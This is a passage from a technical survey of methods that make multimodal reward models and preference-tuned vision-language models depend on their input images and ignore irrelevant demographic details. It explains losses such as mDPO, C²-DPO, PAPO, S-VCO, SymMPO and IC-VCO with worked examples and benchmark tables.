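| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The bottom row shows that a model can predict most of the labels from the text alone. This is clearest in POVID, where the rejected responses are correct answers with false details inserted. The insertions often read like unnecessary additions, which a model can spot without the image. Length explains only part of the problem, because text-only models remained accurate on test sets where the preferred responses were, on average, no longer than the rejected ones.

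A model that is accurate without images may still use them when it has them, so a stronger test is to try each model on the other two datasets, where the same textual clues may not work. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on a model's own dataset to 68.1% on the others. Li and colleagues then split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether a text-only reward model ranked them correctly. The model trained with images was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Even a model that used images well would do somewhat worse on those pairs, because they probably include more that are difficult or mislabelled. But a difference this large suggests that the two models often rely on the same clues.

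Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the full one and gives each training pair the weight

w = L_text / ( L_text + L_full )

where L_text and L_full are the two models' losses on that pair. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.3, the text doesn't reveal the answer but the image helps, and the weight is 0.8. If they are 0.05 and 0.45, the text is enough, and the weight is 0.1. A mislabelled pair will tend to have a high loss in both models, which gives it a weight of about 0.5, so the formula doesn't single out label errors for extra training.

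Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The new reward models were also better at choosing the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, answers scored 43.4 with no selection, 39.9 when chosen by the ordinary RLHF-V reward model, and 44.5 when chosen by the reweighted version. The text-only model is needed only during training, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run.

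### Rewards that respond to demographic details

A reward can also depend on the prompt in ways it shouldn't. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race (black or white) or gender (female or male). They chose requests where this detail should make no difference, such as asking for cooking instructions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a 4-billion-parameter model, then used Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, to score each response under both versions of the prompt. They analysed only responses with no race or gender words that would need changing to match the other prompt, so the response text was the same in both scorings.

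Identical responses scored 0.243 higher on average under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. Most of this difference has no effect on training. Methods such as GRPO compare responses only within the same prompt, so a constant added to every score under one prompt cancels out, as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss. The difference would matter to a developer who compared scores across prompts, for example to select training data.

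The remaining difference does affect training. Switching from the black prompt to the white prompt raised the scores of responses written for the white prompt by 0.331, but raised those of responses written for the black prompt by only 0.153. The average, 0.242, is the constant. Half the difference, 0.089, is the bonus a response receives under the prompt it was written for. The bonus for gender was 0.146. The reward model slightly favours responses tailored to a detail that should be irrelevant, and reinforcement learning can amplify that preference.

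When Demir and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its rewards rose, but its answers to the two versions of a prompt grew further apart in content and tone. In one of their examples, a model trained with one of the milder remedies described a champion of gender inclusion when asked about the role of a female change management executive, while its answer about a male executive covered general management.

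Their most successful remedy compares the two sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x be the female version of a prompt and x′ the male version, with responses y and y′. A function τ swaps the gendered words in a response, turning "she" into "he", for example. The training adds a penalty for two gaps:

gap under x = E[ r(x, y) ] − E[ r(x, τ(y′)) ]

gap under x′ = E[ r(x′, y′) ] − E[ r(x′, τ(y)) ]

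penalty = ½ (gap under x)² + ½ (gap under x′)²

Suppose that, under the female prompt, the answers written for a woman have an average reward of 6.0, and the answers written for a man average 5.2 after the words are swapped. The gap is 0.8. If the reward model adds a constant to every score under this prompt, both averages rise equally and the gap stays at 0.8.

Three simpler remedies had drawbacks. Training the model to assign similar probabilities to each next word under both prompts worked well on multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model still inserted short demographic phrases that made the rest of the text diverge. Averaging each response's rewards under the two prompts doesn't penalise unequal treatment, because a response with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with rewards of 5 and 5. Comparing the two groups' average rewards, each under its own prompt, mixes real differences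 between the answers with the irrelevant constant.

Comparing under the same prompt gave the most consistent open-ended answers, as judged by three language models. Its reward was about the same as ordinary GRPO's on prompts without demographic details. The judges agreed only modestly beyond chance, although averaging over many answers reduces the noise. No remedy made the model as consistent as it had been before reinforcement learning. The reward model also stays biased, because the penalty only limits what the policy learns from it. Because τ uses fixed word lists, it misses names and subtler clues to a person's background.

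### Deciding which changes should matter

These tests alter the prompt in similar ways but expect different results. A designer therefore has to decide what each change should do to the margin between two fixed responses:

| Change to the input | Example | What the margin should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompt | A question about a bus becomes a request for a recipe | Shrink towards zero, in most cases |
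| Detail that decides the answer | The red bus becomes blue | Reverse |
| Irrelevant detail | A different person asks for the same cooking instructions | Stay the same |
| Relevant demographic detail | "Notable female filmmakers" becomes "notable male filmmakers" | Change with the answer |

Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts to develop a policy for labelling pairs of prompts that differ in a demographic detail. A pair is "dependent" if the detail changes what a correct answer contains. This happens when the detail makes the request factually impossible, changes which people the answer should list, alters a medical risk or concerns a service that differs between groups. A pair is "invariant" if both people should get the same advice, and "agnostic" if the advice could reasonably be the same or different, as with advice before a blind date. To prevent overuse of the dependent label,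 labellers must cite the specific content that should differ.

A language model applied this policy to 2,582 pairs and labelled 1,737 invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic. Demir and colleagues describe the labels as contestable value judgements. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the evaluation rubrics, because they don't want to present their judgements as ground truth.

They also tested whether a model could learn the distinction by training on a mixture of prompts and applying the penalty only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for answers to dependent prompts stayed close to their starting level, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered them. But on multiple-choice questions where the groups should be treated differently, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate than the one trained without it. On yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, where the groups should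 be treated alike, the gap between the groups grew as much as under ordinary GRPO.

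## Training that contrasts the true input with an altered one

Altered inputs can also be used to train a policy directly, without a separate reward model. DPO compares two responses to the same input, while several newer losses keep the response fixed and change the input. A model can lower these losses only by treating the two inputs differently.

### The mDPO loss

Wang and colleagues designed mDPO after finding that DPO without images scored about as well as DPO with them. Here x is a question with its image, x′ is the same question with a damaged copy of the image, and h(x, y) is the implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

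The mDPO loss is the sum of three terms:

- DPO term: −log σ( h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) )
- Conditional term: −log σ( h(x, y_w) − h(x′, y_w) )
- Anchor term: −log σ( h(x, y_w) − δ )

The conditional term contains only the preferred response. It falls when tuning raises that response's probability more with the intact image than with the damaged one.

Suppose the damaged copy of the red-bus photograph no longer shows the bus's colour, and the reference model answers "red" half the time when given this copy. A response-only bonus of 1 for "red" at β = 0.5 raises the chance of "red" from 0.80 to 0.97 with the intact photograph and from 0.50 to 0.88 with the damaged one. The implicit rewards are 0.09 and 0.28 respectively, so the bonus raises the conditional term from 0.69 to 0.79, even though it lowers the DPO term.

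The anchor term addresses a different weakness of DPO. DPO can widen its margin while making the preferred response less likely. With the default δ = 0, the term falls when the preferred response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model.

### Results against DPO on the same data

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same 10,000 Silkie pairs with DPO and with mDPO. The table's two error columns give the percentage of responses that mention something absent from the image, and coverage is the percentage of objects in the image that the model mentions.

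| Model | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, responses with errors | AMBER, responses with errors | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

LLaVA's gain on MMHalBench is small enough to be noise on a test of 96 questions, but the reductions on the two larger benchmarks are not. Human experts also compared Bunny's MMHalBench answers after DPO training with its answers after mDPO training. They preferred the DPO answer in 11% of cases and rated the mDPO answer as good or better in the other 89%.

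Later comparisons by other teams also mostly favour mDPO. Deng and colleagues trained two newer 7-billion-parameter models on two datasets, and mDPO beat DPO in all four cases, by between 0.16 and 1.62 points on an average of five benchmarks. Liu and colleagues, who developed a symmetric loss of their own, retrained LLaVA-1.5 on 21,400 pairs. mDPO did better than DPO on most measures other than Object HalBench, where it made errors in 19.9% of responses and DPO in 12.9%. This is the reverse of the original finding, and the same thing happened with the 13-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is their training data, whose reference captions gave an overview of each scene but few fine details.

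### Whether the model simply says less

A model can avoid mentioning absent objects by mentioning fewer objects, and Bunny's coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues call this decrease minor compared with the fall in hallucination.

Shorter descriptions alone would not explain how much less often Bunny's descriptions contained errors on AMBER after mDPO. Before tuning, 9.8% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image, and 64.9% of its descriptions contained at least one such error. If errors were independent, these rates would imply about ten objects per description. Mentioning 11% fewer objects, in line with the fall in coverage, would then lower the share of descriptions with an error to about 61%, but it fell to 37.7%. LLaVA also made fewer errors after mDPO, even though its coverage rose slightly.

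Bunny's error rate would also fall if it learned to leave out the objects it was least sure of, without reading images any better, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Questions that require a definite answer are a better test. On MMHalBench questions with a false premise about the image, Bunny's score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. This small category accounts for half of mDPO's total lead over DPO on the benchmark. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, accuracy on AMBER's short factual questions was 71.3% with DPO and 80.6% with mDPO for the smaller LLaVA, and 69.2% and 83.8% for the larger one. Saying less can't explain those gains, although a change in how readily the model answers "yes" could explain part of them.

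### What each term and each kind of damage contributes

By default, the damaged image in mDPO is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Wang and colleagues removed the new terms one at a time and also tried other altered images, all with Bunny:

| Loss | Altered image | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, responses with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | – | 2.36 | 40.3 |
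| DPO and conditional term | Crop under 20% | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| All three | Crop under 20% | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| All three | Crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| All three | Mild augmentation (MoCo v2) | 2.82 | 32.3 |
| All three | Unrelated image | 2.81 | 40.7 |

On MMHalBench, the anchor adds 0.08 on its own and the conditional term adds 0.22, but together they add 0.68. One plausible reason is that the conditional term, like the DPO term, depends only on a difference. The model can lower it by making the preferred response much less likely with the cropped image, even if the response also becomes somewhat less likely with the intact one. The anchor discourages the drop with the intact image. Adding anchors that pushed down the implicit rewards of the rejected response and the cropped image brought no clear benefit.

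The choice of altered image matters as much as including the conditional term. With an unrelated image, the error rate on Object HalBench was 40.7%, no better than the 40.3% without the term. Wang and colleagues explain that a random image is too easy to tell apart from the right one, while MoCo v2's augmentations may not make the image clearly worse.

The best way to alter the image may also depend on the setting. Liu and colleagues tested both mDPO and their own loss and found that noisy, synthetic or similar-looking images worked better than black images or crops with half the original width and height. They suggest that a crop may remove what the question is about.

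### The partition functions no longer cancel

The true reward is h(x, y) + β log Z(x), and the second part drops out of the DPO margin because both responses share an input. The conditional term compares one response under two inputs, so the partition functions leave a remainder:

r(x, y_w) − r(x′, y_w) = u + c

u = h(x, y_w) − h(x′, y_w)

c = β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′)

A loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model would be −log σ(u + c). The conditional term is −log σ(u), which silently sets c to zero for every pair. Liu and colleagues compare the gradients:

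Derived loss: −σ( −(u + c) ) · ∇u

Conditional term: −σ( −u ) · ∇u

Since c depends on the reward and the reference model, it stays constant during training. Both gradients therefore point in the same direction for any one pair but differ in size, so leaving out c gives some pairs too much weight and others too little. Deng and colleagues describe the missing term as an uncontrollable offset that varies between training examples.

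In the bus example, let β be 1, and let "red" earn a reward of 1 with the intact photograph. Neither answer earns anything with the damaged one. The best policy then answers "red" with probability 0.92 for the intact photograph and still 0.5 for the damaged one. The implicit rewards are 0.135 and 0, so u is 0.135. The actual rewards differ by 1, so the offset c is the remaining 0.865. At the best policy, the conditional term's gradient has a weight of 0.47, compared with 0.27 for the derived loss, so the conditional term keeps pushing the policy well after it has reached its optimum.

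It also mainly changes how the model responds to the damaged input. The reference model already answers "red" 80% of the time with the intact photograph, so the implicit reward for that answer can't exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22. To reach u = 1, the model has to lower its chance of "red" with the damaged photograph from 0.5 to 0.23 or less. It would then answer "blue" at least 77% of the time for a photograph that shows no colour. Long responses start from much lower probabilities, so their implicit reward with the intact input can rise further.

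The objection does not make the conditional term meaningless. Rearranging u gives

u = β log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x′) ) − β log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x′) )

which is how much tuning has increased the image's effect on the preferred response. That is a reasonable thing to train, even if it no longer follows from a model of human preferences. How much the missing offset costs in practice is an empirical question.

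Deng and colleagues could not calculate the offset, because Z sums over every possible response. In their experiments, a loss that contrasts images scored 1.97 points lower than a DPO loss that contrasts responses on one dataset, and 0.56 points lower on another. The mismatch in Z may not explain the whole gap, since the two losses also train the model on different comparisons. The complete mDPO loss still beat DPO in the same experiments. Its anchor may be part of the reason, because removing the anchor terms from the team's own method lowered its score by 2.2 points.

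### Learning to recognise damage

A crop or a black rectangle is easy to spot, so the model can satisfy the conditional term without reading intact images any better. Suppose it learns to answer "unclear" whenever a photograph looks damaged and otherwise behaves as before. Its implicit reward for "red" is 0 with the intact photograph and strongly negative with the damaged one, so the conditional term is close to zero, but the model still names the wrong colour for one intact photograph in five. The model that Ahmed and colleagues trained on blank images behaved much like this.

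Deng and colleagues raise the same concern about altered images that differ from the original in style or background, so they edit a single detail instead. They measured similarity to the originals with CLIP, a network that compares images. Edited images averaged 94.7 and synthetic ones 72.9. Training accuracy was lower on the edited pairs, as expected if the easy cues were gone. Replacing synthetic images with edited ones raised mDPO's average score by 0.38 points on one model and 0.54 on the other, which is consistent with a shortcut that had a modest effect.

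In image generation, a model's own mistakes can supply altered inputs that do not look damaged. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce condition preference optimization (*CPO*) for models that draw an image to match a control signal, such as a human pose, an outline or a depth map. They generate an image from the true signal, then run a detector on it to recover the slightly wrong signal that the image actually follows. CPO keeps the original image fixed and trains the model to prefer the true signal over the recovered one. The usual alternative, DPO, compares two generated images, which may also differ in colour, background or quality. Lyu and colleagues prove that the CPO loss has lower variance, and their method needs one generated image per example where their DPO pipeline needed 20. On a test of human poses, CPO raised precision from 72.5 to 88.0, against a ceiling of 92.5 set by the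 detector. The gains for outlines and depth maps were much smaller. CPO also needed the original training loss as a regulariser. Without it, images of labelled scenes followed the control signal more closely, but their quality score got worse.

### Comparing margins with C²-DPO

Ko and colleagues avoid the partition-function problem by training the model to increase its Contextual Preference Gain, m(x) − m(x′), where x′ is the input with some context missing. Each margin compares two responses to one input, so its partition function cancels. The loss of their method, Context-Calibrated DPO or C²-DPO, is

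−log σ( m(x) ) − λ_c log σ( m(x) − m(x′) ) − λ_u log σ( m(x′) )

The first term is ordinary DPO, the second rewards a larger margin when the context is present, and the third applies DPO to the input with context missing. Without the third term, the model could widen the gap by getting worse at the incomplete input. With both weights at 0.5, three possible outcomes have these losses:

| Margin with context | Margin without context | Loss without the third term | Full loss |
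|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.34 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the model now prefers the wrong response when the context is missing and has not improved when the context is present. This change lowers the shorter loss but not the full loss.

Using margins also weakens the damage shortcut. If a model answers "unclear" whenever it notices that something is missing from the input, both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely, so the margin stays the same and the loss does not fall.

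The third term is appropriate only if the remaining input still supports the preferred response. In the main trials it does, because Ko and colleagues remove a caption and leave the image in place. If they removed the only photograph of the bus, a well-behaved model should favor neither "red" nor "blue", but the third term would train it to prefer "red" anyway, which is an unconditional preference.

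### Trials of C²-DPO

The main comparison is with C-DPO, which is DPO on the same images, captions and response pairs. The table also includes DPO without captions. It gives the percentage of responses that mention absent objects on Object HalBench and AMBER's hallucination score, and lower is better for both:

| Training | LLaVA-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
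|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| C-DPO | 5.9 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| C-DPO plus the second term | 5.9 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| C-DPO plus the third term | 7.1 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 22.5 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding captions to the training data, and the new loss contributes about one percentage point. Ko and colleagues report a 36% relative reduction for the Qwen model, from 2.5% to 1.6%. On a benchmark of 300 examples, the size Wang and colleagues used, that is about three responses. Scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed.

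Neither added term helped on its own, which fits the reasoning behind the third term. This result also complicates the claim that low Contextual Preference Gain causes hallucination, because hallucination did not fall when the second term alone trained the model to increase that gain.

There is only weak evidence that C²-DPO makes models use their images more. Ko and colleagues tried other altered inputs with the Qwen model. Removing the image or adding noise to it, while keeping the caption, gave AMBER scores of 18.2 and 18.1, slightly worse than C-DPO's 17.5, although Object HalBench still improved. They suggest that damaging the image removes the evidence responses should be based on, and that removing the caption is safer.

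The method's gains were larger in some other settings. When the researchers hid half of the caption text during training, the Object HalBench rate was 13.0% for C-DPO and 8.4% for C²-DPO. Adding the two terms to RDPO, the variant that corrects for length, lowered its rate from 3.4% to 1.7% and its AMBER score from 38.7 to 29.0.

Ko and colleagues also tested text alone, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The full input was the prompt and the altered input was empty. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 24.1% to 25.9% for DPO and from 33.5% to 34.1% for SimPO. Here the third term trains the model to prefer one response over another without a prompt, so the preference can depend only on the responses. The second term counteracts this by rewarding a larger margin when the prompt is present. The small rise in win rate can't show which effect dominated, because responses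 also win comparisons on qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as a clear style. A test that swapped the prompts and kept the responses fixed could show which effect was stronger.

### Rewarding a difference between intact and masked images

Reinforcement learning has no fixed pairs of responses, but it can use altered inputs in a similar way. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO on visual problems and traced 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, adds a bonus for answering differently when most of the image is hidden. The policy maximises

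GRPO objective + γ · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x′) ) − η₁ · H( π(·|x) ) − η₂ · H( π(·|x′) )

where x′ contains the same image with, typically, 60% of its patches masked at random. The last two terms penalise entropy, and the team added them after some runs collapsed.

PAPO raised average accuracy across nine benchmark scores from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the gains were 2.8 points for the smaller model and 8.2 for the larger. The 8.2-point gain is inflated because the ordinary DAPO run used for comparison collapsed late in training. About three fifths of the larger model's total gain with GRPO came from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. In a second manual check, models trained with PAPO made 30.5% fewer perception errors.

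The counting result is encouraging because counting objects requires looking at the image. Accuracy on the mathematical benchmarks is weaker evidence of input dependence, because Ye and colleagues obtained more than half of the usual gain on geometry by training on grey canvases.

### How a model can game the masking bonus

The KL bonus measures how much the answer changes, and it takes no account of whether the change is for the better. The bus example, with a masked photograph that hides the colour, gives these values in nats (units based on the natural logarithm):

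| Policy | Chance of "red", intact | Chance of "red", masked | Accuracy, intact | KL bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always right when intact | 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always wrong when intact | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Unchanged when intact, "blue" when masked | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80% | 3.19 |

The reward for correct answers separates the second row from the third but not the first from the last, because the model earns rewards only for answers to intact images. By far the largest bonus therefore goes to a policy that has learned nothing about intact images and gives an extreme answer to masked ones. Penalising entropy does not prevent this, since a policy that answers "blue" 99% of the time has very low entropy.

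In the failures that Wang and colleagues observed, the model lost both the KL bonus and correct answers, rather than gaining a high bonus at the expense of correct answers. When the bonus was too large, the model began to insert unrelated words into its reasoning. Its rewards collapsed, its entropy rose for both intact and masked images, and the KL bonus then dropped sharply. For the 3-billion-parameter model, raising γ from 0.005 to 0.02 improved average accuracy from 48.6% to 49.9%, but raising it to 0.04 cut accuracy to 34.4%. Without the entropy terms, the larger model collapsed at 0.02. Completely black images caused collapse sooner and gave smaller gains than partial masks. The team attributes this to black images teaching the model to attend to the picture regardless of what it contains.

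Three remedies prevented the collapse in the 7-billion-parameter model: a stronger KL penalty against the reference model, an entropy penalty for intact images, and entropy penalties for both intact and masked images. The last gave the best accuracy. Penalising entropy only for masked images delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Successors to PAPO

A large KL value can also come from a model that overreacts to any change in the pixels. *PRPO* (2026) points out that masking alone can't distinguish this brittleness from a real reliance on the image, and adds a second test with a tiny random disturbance δ that leaves the content intact. For small δ, the divergence is approximately

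KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the output distribution reacts to each direction of change in the image. A model that reads the image well should have a large KL under masking and a small one under this disturbance.

*Thinking with Deltas* builds both requirements into the training objective. It rewards divergence between the model's outputs for the original image and a masked copy, and penalises divergence between its outputs for the original and a noisy copy. It also penalises entropy, because a model could otherwise meet the second requirement by spreading its probability evenly over all outputs. Across ten tests of mathematical and medical reasoning, the GRPO version averaged 62.3% with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model and 69.7% with the larger, compared with 60.4% and 67.2% for PAPO. The noise requirement makes it harder for a model to gain reward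 by reacting to every disturbance, but the model could still learn to recognise masks in particular.

Other methods apply the comparison to individual tokens, since a word such as "therefore" depends on the image much less than "red" does. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) explains why KL divergence suits this purpose better than the drop in entropy when the image is added. Suppose a model choosing between "red" and "blue" gives "red" a probability of 0.99 without the image and "blue" a probability of 0.99 with it. The entropy is 0.08 bits in both cases, so the drop is zero, while the KL divergence is 6.5 bits.

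*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such token scores to filter and reweight the ordinary learning signal. The extra pass over a masked image lengthened training of a 7-billion-parameter model from 15.5 to 17 hours. The paper acknowledges that the scores depend on how the image is altered and that it showed the benefits only on reasoning tasks. In open-ended work such as detailed captioning, it is less clear which words should depend on the image.

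## Training on paired inputs whose correct answers differ

A model can learn to recognise a cropped or masked photograph, but a second intact photograph is harder to dismiss. If the bus is red in one photograph and blue in the other, the answers "red" and "blue" are each right for one photograph and wrong for the other. A reward that depends only on the response can't fit both labels, so its loss can't fall below a certain level.

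### Two ways to compare four rewards

Let x be the red-bus photograph with its question, x′ the blue-bus photograph with the same question, y the answer "red" and y′ the answer "blue". Each answer has an implicit reward h under each photograph, which makes four rewards. A loss can compare the two answers to one photograph:

−log σ( h(x, y) − h(x, y′) ) − log σ( h(x′, y′) − h(x′, y) )

Or it can compare one answer under the two photographs:

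−log σ( h(x, y) − h(x′, y) ) − log σ( h(x′, y′) − h(x, y′) )

In both losses, the two differences add up to the same total: the reward for the two correct matches minus the reward for the two wrong ones. Parts of the reward that depend only on the answer or only on the photograph, including the partition functions, cancel out in this total. The partition functions still distort the individual terms of the second loss, but by equal amounts in opposite directions.

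With β = 0.5, four policies for the bus photographs have these losses:

| Policy | Chance of "red", red bus | Chance of "red", blue bus | Loss comparing answers | Loss comparing photographs | Input dependence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| "Red" favoured for both buses | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.63 | 1.45 | 0.13 |
| Improved on the red bus only | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
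| Correct colour favoured for both | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

DPO on the red bus alone gave the second and third policies the same loss. With DPO on the pair, a policy that favours "red" for every input has a higher loss than the untrained policy.

### S-VCO: the same answer under two images

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, compare photographs, with the question alone as a midpoint. Their method, S-VCO, has a term for attending to the matching image and a term for rejecting the contradictory one:

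Attend: −log σ( h(x, y) − h(∅, y) )

Reject: −log σ( h(∅, y) − h(x′, y) )

Here ∅ is the question with no image. The full loss adds the same two terms for y′ with the images swapped.

In the last row of the table, "red" has an implicit reward of 0.09 for the red bus and −0.91 for the blue one. The two terms are smallest when the reward without an image is at the midpoint, about −0.41, and the same holds for "blue". Training toward the midpoint should therefore also make both answers less likely when the photograph is missing, which leaves more probability for other responses, such as saying that the model can't see a photograph. Wu and colleagues did not test for this.

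They took their pairs from two existing collections of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a left–right position. Most of the second images are synthetic. To find pairs that are hard but valid, they kept those that one image network scored as similar overall and another, more sensitive to visual detail, scored as different. GPT-4o then turned the captions into a question and two answers. About 11,000 of 128,000 pairs went into the final set.

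The table gives the average improvement over the untuned model across nine measures, in percent. "Ordinary pairs" are about 10,000 pairs of responses to the same image, and "contrast pairs" are the new set:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary pairs | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| mDPO, ordinary pairs | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| DPO, contrast pairs | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| mDPO, contrast pairs | 1.4 | 4.7 |
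| S-VCO, contrast pairs | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| S-VCO without the swapped terms | – | 6.0 |
| Supervised training on both answers | – | −2.0 |

Changing the data improved plain DPO by five to seven points, as much as changing the loss from DPO to S-VCO did. The swapped terms added 2.6 points.

These figures probably make S-VCO look better than it is. Two of the nine measures come from the small MMHalBench test and account for more than half of the second model's average gain. The team also picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks. To keep training stable, they trained mDPO on the first model at a tenth of the other methods' learning rate, which may explain mDPO's poor result there.

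### SymMPO: two answers to the same image

Liu and colleagues, who raised the partition-function objection to mDPO, avoid the problem with symmetric multimodal preference optimization (SymMPO), which compares different answers for the same image. They match each of 21,400 images with the most similar other image, as measured by CLIP, and ask the same question about both. A vision model captions each image, and a language model sorts the claims in several draft answers by whether they agree with the caption. The language model then writes a good answer from the claims that agree and a bad one from those that don't. The good answer for each image also serves as a rejected answer for its match.

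Let m be the margin of y over y′ for the first image, and m′ the margin of y′ over y for the second. The SymMPO loss combines four parts:

- ordinary DPO, with the good and bad answers to the first image
- the pair loss, −log σ(m) − log σ(m′), with a weight of 0.5
- margin consistency, (m − m′)² / β², with a weight of 0.0001
- anchor terms like those in mDPO, one for each good answer

On the same data, SymMPO did slightly better than mDPO on almost every measure. Accuracy on AMBER's short factual questions rose from 80.6% with mDPO to 82.6% with SymMPO for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, and from 83.8% to 84.9% for the 13-billion version. On HallusionBench, a test that includes visual illusions, it rose from 42.8% to 44.3% for the smaller model and from 39.9% to 44.6% for the larger. On Object HalBench, the two methods were within one point of each other and both did worse than plain DPO.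 SymMPO did worse than mDPO only when the second image was completely black, since no answer about a black image is worth preferring.

### When the two margins should be equal

Liu and colleagues justify the consistency term by the similarity of the images: if the inputs are nearly identical, the margins should be too. There is a better argument for it. Suppose the photographs contribute p to each margin, and the model also favours "red" by d whatever it sees. Then

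m = p + d

m′ = p − d

and m − m′ is 2d. The term penalises a response-only preference directly.

For a given total margin, the pair loss is already smallest when the two margins are equal, but this effect weakens once both answers are safely ahead. Evening out margins of 5 and 3 to 4 and 4 lowers the weighted pair loss by only 0.01. At β = 0.1, the consistency term adds 0.04 to the loss for the same gap, despite its tiny weight.

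Requiring equal margins is reasonable when the two answers are equally well written and equally wrong for each other's images, as "red" and "blue" are. It is less reasonable when one mistake is worse than the other. Telling a patient with a tumour that the scan is clear is worse than the reverse, so the margins should differ. Equal margins are also less reasonable when one photograph shows its colour clearly and the other was taken at dusk, or when an answer is partly right for both images. For example, "There is a bus" is true of both photographs, while "There is a red bus" is true of only one. Such overlap is common with retrieved neighbours, because retrieval doesn't guarantee that the details in one answer are false for the other image.

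The experiments provide little evidence about whether the term helps. Removing it raised the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 42.7% to 54.2%, but that is a difference of only 11 answers out of 96. On AMBER, a far larger benchmark, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

### Both images in one context

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues put the two images into a single input. Their method is in-context visual contrastive optimization, or IC-VCO. The model receives both photographs, in random order, and the prompt ends with an instruction to respond based on the first or the second. If M is the pair of photographs and q the question with an instruction that points to the red bus, the loss is

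−log σ( h(M, q, y) − h(M, q, y′) )

and a second term swaps the instruction and the answers. Both answers share the whole input, so the partition functions cancel, as they do in SymMPO. The difference from SymMPO is that the model can look from one photograph to the other while it learns which detail separates them.

Users normally supply one image, so the loss also includes ordinary DPO on each photograph alone and a distillation term that transfers the preference from the two-image setting to the single-image one. If the model prefers "red" with probability 0.9 given both photographs and 0.6 given only the red bus, the term raises the 0.6 towards 0.9. The term does not apply if the two-image preference is wrong or the single-image preference is already stronger.

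Deng and colleagues compared the methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, with second images either generated from captions or edited from the originals. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training | LLaVA-Interleave, generated | LLaVA-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
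| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| S-VCO | 60.8 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| SymMPO | 61.5 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| IC-VCO | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

The leads that S-VCO and SymMPO had over mDPO in their own teams' experiments mostly disappear here. One reason may be that the team split each pair into two training examples for DPO and mDPO, so those methods also saw each answer preferred once and rejected once. The team also left out SymMPO's ordinary DPO part, which needs extra labels. This reduced SymMPO to DPO on paired data plus the consistency and anchor terms, and it scored up to 1.7 points above DPO. The anchor term is more likely than the consistency term to explain that gain, since IC-VCO did much worse without its anchors.

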